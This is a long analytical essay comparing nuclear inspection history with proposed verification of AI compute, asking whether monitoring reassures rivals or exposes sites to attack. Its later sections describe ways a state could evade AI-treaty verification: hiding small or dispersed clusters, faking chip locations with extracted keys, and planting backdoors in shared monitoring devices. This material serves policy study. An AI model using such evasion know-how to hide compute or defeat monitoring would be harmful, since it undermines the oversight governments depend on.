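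Aerial photographs made it possible to plan an attack on China, but the expected consequences of attacking were still too serious. This counts against any simple version of the exposure thesis. China also kept building while under observation, which shows why the reassurance thesis requires a credible threat of force.

The photographs also gave poor early warning. In August 1964, American analysts correctly judged that the Chinese test site would be ready within about two months. But they did not realize that a plant at Lanzhou was already enriching uranium for the bomb, so they wrongly doubted that China would have enough nuclear material for a test before the end of the year.

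### Reactors in Iraq and Syria

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. The reactor was under *safeguards*, the records and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that a country is not diverting declared nuclear material to weapons. Fuhrmann notes that these safeguards should have made it difficult for Iraq to use Osirak for a bomb.

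Israel did not need inspectors to find Iraq's Osirak reactor. It had approached Iran about joint strikes on Iraq's nuclear facilities as early as 1977, and Iranian jets had already hit Osirak, with little effect, in September 1980. Israel's leaders feared what Iraq would later do with the reactor. After Israel's own raid, Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and destroyed Israel.

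Inspections could not settle that fear, because they could show that Iraq was obeying the rules in 1981 but not that it would keep admitting inspectors once the reactor had produced something useful. Osirak is evidence that monitoring may fail to reassure when the real worry is a commitment problem. It is weak evidence for the exposure thesis, because nothing suggests that the inspections made the attack easier.

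Iraq's nuclear work was much harder to see after the Osirak raid. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) point out in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* that France refused to help the program again. But when the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear plants during the 1991 Gulf War, it missed some because it did not know they existed or where they were. Historians disagree about how far the raid caused Iraq to work in secret. If it did, attacking a visible site prevented later monitors from seeing much of what they could otherwise have seen.

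Syria built a reactor at al Kibar with North Korean help and never declared it to the IAEA. Israel discovered the reactor through its own intelligence and bombed it in September 2007, before it began operating. Syria bulldozed what was left, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more.

Before the raid, Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb the site. Bush wrote in his memoir that the mission would have been militarily easy, but that attacking a sovereign country without warning or a public justification would cause "severe blowback." He also recalled that American intelligence was highly confident that the building was a reactor but much less sure that Syria had a weapons program. Both governments knew where the reactor was, but only Israel attacked it.

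When Israel discovered Syria's secret reactor, it gained both proof of the investment and a target. The case fits the reassurance thesis if the chance of detection was too low to deter Syria from building in secret. It fits the exposure thesis equally well, because Israel could not have attacked the reactor before finding it.

The two raids also suggest that attacking an inspected site carries a political penalty. Many policymakers condemned Israel's 1981 strike on the safeguarded reactor at Osirak, and some saw it as an attack on the inspection system itself. Few leaders criticized its 2007 strike on Syria's undeclared reactor. But the penalty was too small to stop Israel in 1981 or to keep it from using force again in 2007.

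### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

After the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and to admit inspectors from the IAEA and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission. Iraq hid parts of its nuclear program and most of its biological program for years. The hidden parts became known after Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995 over a family dispute. Because this discovery depended on luck, it gave Washington little confidence in its own ability to catch Iraq hiding weapons programs.

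By 1996, Iraq had suspended the programs but planned to resume them once international sanctions ended. The United States did not know about the suspension, and the inspectors could not prove it to Washington's satisfaction.

Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, explain why Iraq did not give inspectors full access. The United States was secretly helping Saddam's domestic opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA placed its people in the inspection teams and reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. So Saddam had good reason to think the inspections threatened his life as well as any weapons he might have.

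In Iraq, the sites that mattered most for verification were also the most dangerous for the regime to reveal. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he lived in them, and inspectors who searched them could learn how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programs and protecting Saddam. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. On captured audiotapes, Saddam and his senior officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

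The information was mainly useful for a coup, and it was broader than the targeting knowledge a bomber needs. It could still help the monitor act against the builder, so Iraq is the clearest case of the danger the exposure thesis describes.

The United States also used force during the inspections, firing cruise missiles at the Zaafaraniyah uranium enrichment plant in January 1993 to punish Iraq for not fully complying. In December 1998, after the inspectors had left, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for several days. They said they aimed to weaken its weapons programs, but Fuhrmann finds that only one target seems to have been relevant to nuclear weapons. Inspectors did not return for almost four years.

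Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons. Some intelligence analysts pointed out that the obstruction might also be meant to protect the regime, but their view had little influence. In 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded, as they had in 1997 and 1999, that Iraq was still pursuing forbidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman report that this conclusion rested almost entirely on presumption. The lack of direct evidence did not surprise the agencies, because Iraq had been good at hiding things.

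Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. In March 2003, the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons program. The United States invaded that month. It found no stockpiles or active program, so this was a mistaken preventive war.

Both theses describe part of what went wrong. The United States lacked reassurance, but partly because Iraq had good reason to fear exposure.

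Scholars disagree about whether fuller inspections could have prevented the Iraq War. Debs and Monteiro doubted that inspectors could ever have proved that Iraq had no program. Coe and Vaynman reply that inspectors could have watched every possible site permanently, at a small cost compared with that of the war. They cite the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion and established that the weapons were gone. But the group worked under a military occupation, after Saddam's government had fallen, so its success does not show that a government hoping to survive could allow such a thorough search.

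Coe and Vaynman also conclude that the war would not have happened if transparency had been safe for Iraq. This assumes that Washington was mainly worried about the weapons. If some American leaders wanted to remove Saddam regardless of the weapons, even perfect inspections might only have taken away their best public argument for war.

In North Korea, inspections set off a crisis but not a war. In the early 1990s, IAEA inspectors found irregularities at North Korean nuclear plants, and North Korea responded to calls for special inspections by announcing that it would leave the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. William Perry, then US secretary of defense, later said that the United States had been prepared to risk a war to stop the program. The inspectors' findings led to threats of force, but they also gave the two sides a reason to negotiate, and a 1994 deal, the Agreed Framework, ended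 the crisis for a time.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran's main enrichment sites had been under IAEA inspection for years when Israel began bombing the country on June 13, 2025. On June 22, the United States bombed nuclear facilities at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The inspectors had measured the material that worried the attackers most, uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. The agency calculated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of it on June 13. Radio Farda's *آژانس*, a Persian-language news report from November 2025, says that by the agency's standard this would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

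On June 12, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due there the next day, but the war started and the bombing prevented the visit. In November 2026, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to a confidential IAEA report described by Reuters and cited in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026). Diplomats suspect that the plant is in a tunnel complex that the attackers hit. Satellite images show vehicles near the tunnels but cannot show whether there is nuclear material inside the plant.

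Within a week of the American strikes, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, accused the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, of "malicious intent" for asking to visit the damaged sites. A few days later, President Masoud Pezeshkian put into force a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iranian officials and state media have also alleged that the agency passed confidential information to Israel.

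No independent evidence has confirmed that inspection data was used to target the strikes. The attackers did not need inspectors to learn where the sites were. Iran had acknowledged the once-secret Fordow plant, near Qom, in 2009. Years before the war, Fuhrmann listed it with Natanz and Isfahan among the sites an attacker would probably have to destroy. Details from inside the plants may have reached the attackers through the agency or through spies, but the public record does not establish this.

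The inspections did supply an argument for attacking. On the first day of the war, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs, a number anyone could have roughly calculated from the agency's published figures. This supports the early-warning part of the exposure thesis better than the claim about targeting. But Israel might have attacked without those figures, since its leaders had called for strikes on Iran for more than a decade.

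Iran's case is hard to reconcile with the reassurance thesis. It enriched uranium largely in view of inspectors while the United States and Israel were threatening force. Perhaps it doubted the threats, or thought that stopping short of a bomb would keep it safe. Iran denies that it sought a weapon. If it wanted the uranium only as a bargaining tool, the attackers could see the material but had to guess its purpose.

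The attacks then left the monitors with much less information:

- By late June 2025, the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety.
- In November 2025, inspectors were visiting several sites that the June attacks had not hit, according to Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*.
- On February 28, 2026, another war broke out, and Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, based on reporting by the news agency AFP, says that it also damaged nuclear facilities.
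- In September 2026, the IAEA's governing board referred Iran to the Security Council for breaking its reporting obligations, the first such referral in 20 years. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that month but no other facility.
- In October 2026, Grossi told the Security Council that his inspectors had been ready to return for many months, but that Iran was still not providing the necessary information and access, as Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports.

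By mid-November 2026, the IAEA could not say where Iran's enriched uranium was or how much of it remained. In its latest report, the agency proposed "incremental steps" toward inspections, and Iran had announced no date for them. The agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, but as Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly warns, this failure of verification does not prove that it did.

Iran's experience gives other governments a reason to distrust inspections, regardless of what happened to the agency's data. Iran declared its main sites and lost them, then found that refusing access left its enemies uncertain about its program. But secrecy has not kept Iran safe either. It went through a second war with most inspectors shut out, and the agency now cannot clear it of further nuclear work even if it has done none.

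### What the statistics add

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines when states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of countries without nuclear weapons between 1941 and 2000. Their definition of serious consideration includes cases in which leaders authorized an attack that never took place, asked another country to help with one, or argued for one in private as heads of government or cabinet members.

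Fuhrmann and Kreps find that a country is more likely to attack another's nuclear program, or seriously consider it, if the two have recently fought, if the country building the program is highly autocratic, or if the two have very different foreign policy interests. The estimated coefficient for past violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. An estimate this large relative to its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance, but the coefficient alone does not show how many more attacks to expect. A later team reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same coefficient, which confirms the calculation but does not test whether the finding would hold in new data.

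The study found little sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation held attackers back. But India called off a strike on Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because its leaders expected condemnation, and Bush gave a similar reason for not attacking Syria's reactor. A concern that was decisive in a few cases may not show up in an average across many pairs of countries.

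None of the three factors measures what the monitor knew, so the study does not test either thesis directly. It does suggest that hostility explains much of the pattern. A monitor that regards the builder as a dangerous enemy may find a reason to attack whether its information is good or bad.

In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps argued from their findings that an attack on Iran was less likely than most news coverage implied. They counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria, and Israel had fought several wars with each of those countries but none with Iran. Israel and Iran exchanged direct strikes twice in 2024, however, so their June 2025 war is not clear evidence against the study. The study's doubts about what bombing could achieve have held up better. It warned that Iran had spread its program over many sites and might have others that an attacker would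 not know to target.

Early and Gartzke (2021) come closer to measuring information. In *Spying from Space*, they examine which pairs of states had military disputes with high casualties between 1950 and 2010. These disputes were significantly less likely if either the potential attacker or its target had reconnaissance satellites, and especially if both did. In an essay for the Lowy Institute, they add that the finding about attacks on satellite owners holds after they account for power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

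Early and Gartzke's explanation is that satellites spy openly. Unlike a spy, who is useful only until he is caught, a satellite keeps working even when everyone knows it is there. An attacker that has to gather an army in full view loses the advantage of surprise and may decide against war. Early and Gartzke acknowledge that satellites also help attackers, but they expect an advantage that both sides can see, and that neither can easily remove, to lead to concessions more often than to fighting.

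This supports the reassurance thesis for large wars, but it may not apply to preventive strikes, which need little visible preparation. The Osirak raid used a handful of aircraft and killed eleven people, so a study of high-casualty disputes could easily leave out attacks like it. The first two states with spy satellites were also nuclear superpowers, and nuclear weapons might explain some of their caution.

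Attackers do not always stop when their preparations are seen, either. In January 2022, as Russian troops gathered near Ukraine, Gartzke and Early wrote in Good Authority that the loss of surprise could make President Vladimir Putin hesitate. Russia invaded the next month, although people around the world had been seeing photographs of the buildup for weeks. The invasion shows that a determined government may attack without waiting for a chance to surprise its target, though one war does not overturn an average over sixty years.

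### Programs and attacks that left no record

A nuclear program that never started leaves little for historians to study, and this gap could mislead them. Suppose there are 100 rivalries like the two-period example from earlier, in which the detection probability has to reach 0.8 to keep the peace. In 60 of them, the probability is 0.9, so no builder invests and no monitor attacks. In the other 40, it is 0.5, and 30 builders invest. Monitors attack 24 of those builders and 6 innocent states.

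A researcher who looked only at countries with programs would find that monitors had attacked 24 of the 30. Monitoring would look dangerous because the data would leave out the 60 rivalries in which it had prevented a program.

Evidence for the exposure thesis can go missing in the same way. Leaders who don't know where a rival's plants are may never ask for an attack plan, and no document will record that better intelligence would have changed their minds. Fuhrmann and Kreps reduce this problem by including attacks that leaders considered and dropped. Their data still depend on governments disclosing those discussions, and American archives are much more open than Soviet or Chinese ones.

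In South Africa, detection may have prevented a nuclear test without leading to an attack. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union spotted what looked like preparations for a test there and asked the United States to help attack one of the country's main nuclear plants. The United States did not agree. Western governments instead protested to South Africa, which did not go ahead with the test but still built nuclear weapons.

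Comparing the better-known cases by whether inspectors were present would also mislead, because weak states were more likely both to be inspected and to be attacked. Other states attacked inspected programs in Iraq and Iran but not the uninspected Soviet and Chinese programs, which makes inspections appear to invite attack. But the Soviet Union and China were large powers that could refuse inspectors and fight back, while Iraq had to accept inspectors in 1991 because it had just lost a war. Syria, which was also weak, lost its reactor to an attack even though it had kept the reactor secret.

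### Rivals that already have nuclear weapons

In all the main cases, the builder did not yet have a usable nuclear weapon. Fuhrmann lists a few others in which it did, so a nuclear arsenal does not make an attack unthinkable. Some prominent Americans called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union seriously considered hitting Chinese nuclear facilities during a border crisis in 1969. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, during the 1991 Gulf War, but they landed nowhere near it.

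But these examples differ greatly from a deliberate attack by one major nuclear power on a program that another considers vital. The Soviet Union did not strike China in 1969, when China had only a small arsenal. By the later Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each locate most of the other's missile silos, and neither attacked them. The information may have reassured them, but fear of retaliation would have led to the same restraint, so we cannot tell from the Cold War which mattered more.

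Timing also works differently for AI. A state that feared a rival's first bomb usually had to attack before the rival could retaliate with it. The United States and China can already retaliate against each other with nuclear weapons, and will be able to at every stage of an AI buildout. Nuclear history doesn't show how large an AI lead would have to look before a leader risked nuclear retaliation, or whether leaders would expect covert sabotage to avoid that risk.

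## What monitoring reveals about an AI buildout

Monitoring makes an attack easier only if it gives the attacker new information. A rival government can already learn a good deal about the largest AI data centers for free. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, publishes a list of 96 sites with their locations, owners, electrical power and estimated computing capacity. The site with the most power, Amazon's data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 megawatts (MW) for its computers, about as much as the imaginary site in the first section.

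Epoch AI's list of frontier data centers began in November 2025 with 13 American sites, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A year later, Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimated that the list covered 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI mostly looks for the biggest sites first and leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024.

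### How outsiders measure a data center

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows what outsiders can learn without the builder's help. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, workers began clearing the land in October 2023. In June 2025, satellite images of the first building showed colored streaks on some of its cooling fans, a sign that the fans were turning. A second building was running by May 2026, when cars were parked in front of it, and a third by August. In September, the local government announced that a fourth had passed a completion step.

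From this evidence, Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 170 MW of computing equipment in operation, with the capacity of 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that researchers use as a common unit for AI hardware. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, that is only 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site by computing capacity. This might reassure American leaders who feared that China was about to overtake them, at least about Horinger.

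To estimate how many chips a site holds, analysts start with the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. They count the cooling units and their fans to work out roughly how much heat the site can remove, and therefore how much power its computers can draw. They then divide that power by the amount each chip needs. If they don't know the type of chip, they infer it from the owner's recent purchases.

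Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Horinger, that range would be about 120 to 240 megawatts. Estimates of the number of chips are less certain because errors about the chip type add to errors about power. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

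Satellite images reveal even less about who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has computing capacity equal to 199,000 H100 chips. It lists Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, as the user but marks this as "speculative."

Public records fill in details that satellites miss. American data centers normally need an air quality permit for their backup generators, and the application can include blueprints. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* reports that a permit database held 312 pages about OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas, under the name Longhorn Data Center. The research firm SemiAnalysis also sells companies a satellite-based model of data center activity, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

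A declaration that gave Horinger's address and number of chips would therefore tell an attacker almost nothing useful, so the exposure thesis gives the builder of such a site no strong reason to refuse to make one. But the declaration would not reassure the monitor much either, since the monitor already knew that the site existed and roughly how large it was.

If both governments declared their sites in the same detail, China would probably reveal more that was not already public. Public permits are harder to find in many places outside the United States, so public records probably show more about American sites than Chinese ones. Even without declarations, China could not count on keeping a large site secret. In 2021, open-source researchers discovered 320 new missile silos there, as Korda recounts in *Eyes in the Sky* (2026), and intelligence agencies presumably see more than those researchers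 do.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

Company announcements and official plans are the easiest evidence to collect, but they describe intentions, which can change. Microsoft, for example, paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China's official target for national computing capacity in 2025 was 300 exaflops, or 300 billion billion calculations per second. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) found projects that would total more than 750 exaflops, but some may never open. Such totals are also hard to compare unless they assume the same numerical precision, because AI chips do many more calculations per second at low precision.

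Chip sales are better evidence of what a country has. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated from financial reports and analysts' figures that the world's AI chips had passed the capacity of 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A later count reached 20.2 million. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of these to the company that owned them.

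China's computing power is harder to measure because its chips come from several sources. Customs records can cover legal imports, but they miss smuggled chips, chips made in China and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts all of these and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world's total, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That range is 3 million H100-equivalents wide, equal to 37 data centers like Horinger.

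Production limits can narrow the range of possible sizes for a secret buildout. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Huawei has little of it. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its usable domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia. A secret Chinese buildout that relied on Huawei's chips would be limited by how much of this memory Huawei could get.

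These totals reassure without revealing where any site is. A declared inventory of chips would make them more accurate, and the monitor could compare it with sales records to see whether any chips were missing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart recommend this approach, tracking chips from the factory onward instead of relying on finding secret data centers, because few companies make advanced chips and a developer can spread one training run over many buildings.

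But the total number of chips doesn't show what they are for, so a builder could declare every chip correctly while using them for the project its rival fears.

### Six ways to check how chips are used

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two jobs. The monitor has to confirm that declared computing is what the builder says it is, and that there is no undeclared computing in either known or hidden data centers. They describe six largely independent "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself if governments implemented it fully. They consider satellite images less robust and treat them as a supplement to the six layers.

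The first three columns of the table summarize their findings. The last is an inference about what else a rival could learn.

| Layer | What it could establish | How ready it is | What else a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | What each chip has been running | Basic versions exist, but secure ones face unsolved problems | Models and code, if the protection fails |
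| Devices that intercept data between chips | Whether the data fits the declared work | Not ready, though some versions could fit existing chips | How the chips work together |
| Sensors outside the chips, such as power meters | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Not ready, and needs separate trusted computers for checking | When the site is busy or out of service |
| Whistleblower programs | Any violation that employees know about | Could start with little preparation | Whatever employees reveal beyond the violation |
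| Interviews with employees | Contradictions in what they say | Could start with little preparation | Who the key people are |
| National intelligence | Any violation, without the builder's consent | Already in use | Anything spies can find, including weak points |

Baker and colleagues outline possible solutions to every technical problem they identify, but they expect that a determined state could get around the first three layers until research has advanced considerably. Their study is an early working paper without formal peer review, so it is better evidence of what engineers might eventually build than of what a treaty could use next year.

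Scher and Thiergart similarly find that most of the methods they survey need years of research first, but that governments can often make up for missing technology by allowing more access. Inspectors could immediately visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. A less intrusive method, which isn't ready yet, would locate chips by having them exchange signals with servers around the world. This might reveal only the general area, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

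Some methods need less access than a full inspection. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the data flow between groups of chips. A group of 128 might have enough outside bandwidth to answer users' questions but too little to join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to enforce the limit, but not access to the builder's code. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that passes between a group of chips and the outside world. The record could later help check whether the builder had described its work truthfully, but it could not reveal undeclared chips elsewhere.

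Inspections help a rival more with some kinds of attack than others. They add little to a missile strike on a site that is already on public maps. They could help a saboteur much more, because inspectors see how the building works inside, how its security is organized and which employees have access. Inspectors may not mean to collect this information, but it's hard to walk through a data center without learning it.

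Devices that send reports from the site avoid some of this, but Daley warns that even summary data can reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable a country's computers are. A rival can keep the data and analyze it later with better AI. The device may also be a danger. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that a partner could hide a backdoor in infrastructure that rivals develop together. They still consider verification research one of the more suitable areas for cooperation.

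Declarations about the biggest sites would reveal little that isn't already public, which supports using them, but this argument does not extend to inspections. To find out what the chips are doing, a monitor has to enter the site or install equipment there, and most of what it learns incidentally is not already public.

### Hidden, dispersed and military sites

The argument that declarations reveal little also fails for any site the monitor does not know about. If the builder declares a secret data center, the monitor may learn both that it exists and where to strike it.

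A state could hide a small data center more easily than a large one. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, if the owner doesn't try to conceal them. A data center of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. A 1 MW data center can use the same cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 chips fits inside a shipping container.

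The 10 MW figure comes from one open analysis, in which a computer program recognized every data center above that size in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but any search for small sites will produce false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide that use more than 0.1 MW. If a test wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, analysts would have 100 to 300 false alarms to investigate.

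Deliberate concealment makes the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but they can't rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000. Their very rough upper limit is about a million chips, the number whose owners may be impossible to identify. One proposal is to put data centers under the sea, but *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says it is unclear whether this could work at the scale that leading AI models require.

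The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic about what an agreement could achieve. It estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips if they worked together, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Most of these chips are in giant data centers, and sales records could lead to many of the others. But the remaining 1.5 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents counted so far would be 300,000, almost four times the capacity of Horinger. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

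A state could try to use such leftovers by linking many small sites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development, argues in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* that several methods working together would make such an operation highly unlikely to stay secret under MIRI's proposed treaty. That conclusion assumes a strict treaty, so it gives little reassurance to a monitor that now has to rely on its own satellites and spies.

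Inspecting the civilian work at some of China's AI data centers could also expose military work. Strider found that at least 88 of 856 organizations involved in these centers had documented ties to the military, the defense industry or organizations under US sanctions.

Suspicion of a covert AI program can grow without evidence. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, a newsletter post, argues that this large Chinese military complex would have room for a huge AI data center. It concedes that there is no public evidence of one, but adds that China would hide any evidence if it had such a program. American intelligence agencies reasoned in much the same way about Iraq before 2003. Inspectors could settle the matter, but the post also says the complex is probably a command center built to survive an attack. To prove there were no AI chips inside, China would have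 to let its main rival study that command center.

### Why computing power is an imperfect measure

The monitor could count all of the builder's chips and still not know how capable the builder's AI is. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach the same result, so a hidden cluster that is too small to matter today may matter in a few years. If the requirement halved every year, a project that now needs 100,000 H100s would need 10,000 after a little more than three years. Satellites begin to miss data centers of that size even when nobody is hiding them.

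Proposed treaties differ greatly in how much computing they would allow, according to a comparison in Koopmanschap and Barten. The draft treaty of 2025 would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, while two other proposals set the limit a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could exceed the lower limit in about a day and a half but would need four years to exceed the higher one, assuming the chips reach 40 percent of their maximum speed at the low precision common in AI training. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach the higher limit in about five months. Whether satellites can detect a violation therefore depends heavily on where the treaty sets the limit.

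The same number of chips can also provide different amounts of useful computing. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. A monitor that compared only hardware specifications would overestimate Chinese developers who had to use that software. It is also often impossible to check afterward which chips produced which model. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no sign of the hardware used for at least 40 percent of top models.

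A state can also steal a model instead of training its own. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI laboratories. If so, China's AI could be stronger than its data centers suggest, because China would need chips only to run a stolen model, not to train it. Beijing would also already know some of what American officials fear inspectors might learn. But the claim is hard to check from outside, and the paper argues for much tighter government security.

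Monitors can make a different kind of error when they try to distinguish training from serving users. A company may double its data centers because it has more customers, and from above this looks the same as preparing for a much larger training run. Serving users can also pose a risk because, as Daley notes, models can gain new abilities without new training when they use more computing power to work out an answer. A limit on training runs would not cover these gains.

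Monitors could instead try to follow the research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms, some for finding covert projects and others for watching organizations that do high-risk work. Monitoring research would address algorithmic progress more directly than counting chips, but it would also bring monitors much closer to what AI companies most want to protect.

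### A realistic detection probability

A rival is almost certain to discover a large data center that its builder makes no effort to hide. But the detection probability also depends on whether the rival can prove what the chips are for. If the rival finds 99 percent of such sites but can prove the chips' purpose in only 40 percent of cases, the detection probability is about 40 percent.

The builder could also hide its project. Suppose it could be exposed by any of three independent sources, perhaps a defector, intercepted messages, or chips unaccounted for in sales records, and each has a one-in-three chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 percent. In practice, the sources would not be fully independent, because a small and loyal staff, for example, would make both defections and careless messages less likely.

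A builder that wants to cheat will compare these options, so averaging them would give the monitor a false sense of security. In the example from the second section, peace required a detection probability of 0.8. With these invented numbers and no inspections, the builder would use the open site and claim it was serving customers. If inspections raised the detection probability there to 0.9, the builder would no longer gain by cheating at that site.

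Hiding would then be the better option, and whether it was worthwhile would depend on its cost. If a hidden project cost twice as much as an open one, the required probability would fall to 0.6, as in the earlier example, and 0.7 would be enough to keep the peace. If hiding cost no more than building in the open, 0.7 would be too low. Hiding probably does cost more, which helps the monitor. But as algorithms improve, a hidden project can be smaller, which makes it cheaper to build and harder to find. An arrangement that works when governments sign it could therefore stop working a few years later, even if the inspectors make no mistakes.

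Governments would also have to agree on how much doubt they will accept. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

Without an agreement, the monitor can use satellite images to locate and target the largest data centers, but it has much weaker evidence about whether they serve the project it fears. If its leaders thought that AI could be decisive and that they could withstand the consequences of an attack, a detection probability of about 0.4 would put the rivalry in the dangerous middle range of the earlier table.

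## Whether AI programs can be stopped by sabotage or strikes

Knowing where a rival's data centers are tempts a monitor to attack only if the attack would work and would be worth its cost. The case for preventive action against an AI program therefore depends on four premises:

1. The builder's success would be decisive, or close enough that the monitor could not live with the result.
2. Sabotage or force can delay that success.
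3. The delay lasts long enough to matter.
4. The builder's response stays limited and does not lead to nuclear war.

All four are matters of degree, and a simple formula shows how they combine. Let *L* be the monitor's loss if the builder succeeds, *s* the chance that an attack works, and *d* the share of the loss that the resulting delay averts. The attack is then worth *sdL* to the monitor. If it costs *c* to carry out, and a nuclear war would cost a further *W*, attacking pays only if the chance of such a war is below

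(*sdL* − *c*) / *W*.

The table gives this limit for some invented numbers. As before, everything the two states dispute is worth 1. The attack subtracts 0.05 from a state's payoff, and a nuclear war subtracts 10. A long delay averts half of the monitor's loss, and a short one averts a tenth.

| Monitor's loss if the builder succeeds | Attack has a 40% chance of causing a long delay | Attack has an 80% chance of causing a long delay | Attack has an 80% chance of causing a short delay |
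|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.5% | never pays |
| 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 19.5% | 39.5% | 7.5% |

Better targeting knowledge might move the monitor from the first column of percentages to the second. In the top row, this triples the risk of nuclear war that the monitor would accept, but only to 1.5 percent. A leader who put the risk at 2 percent would not attack in either case. Raising the stakes from 0.5 to 10 increases the accepted risk much more. Between nuclear powers, leaders' beliefs about AI may therefore matter more than their knowledge of the rival's sites.

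### When leaders would consider an attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, develop a framework for judging when AI might lead to preventive war. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes its four variables:

- what kind of shift in power leaders expect
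- how effective the different preventive strategies would be
- how much those strategies would cost
- how inevitable leaders think a conflict with the rival is

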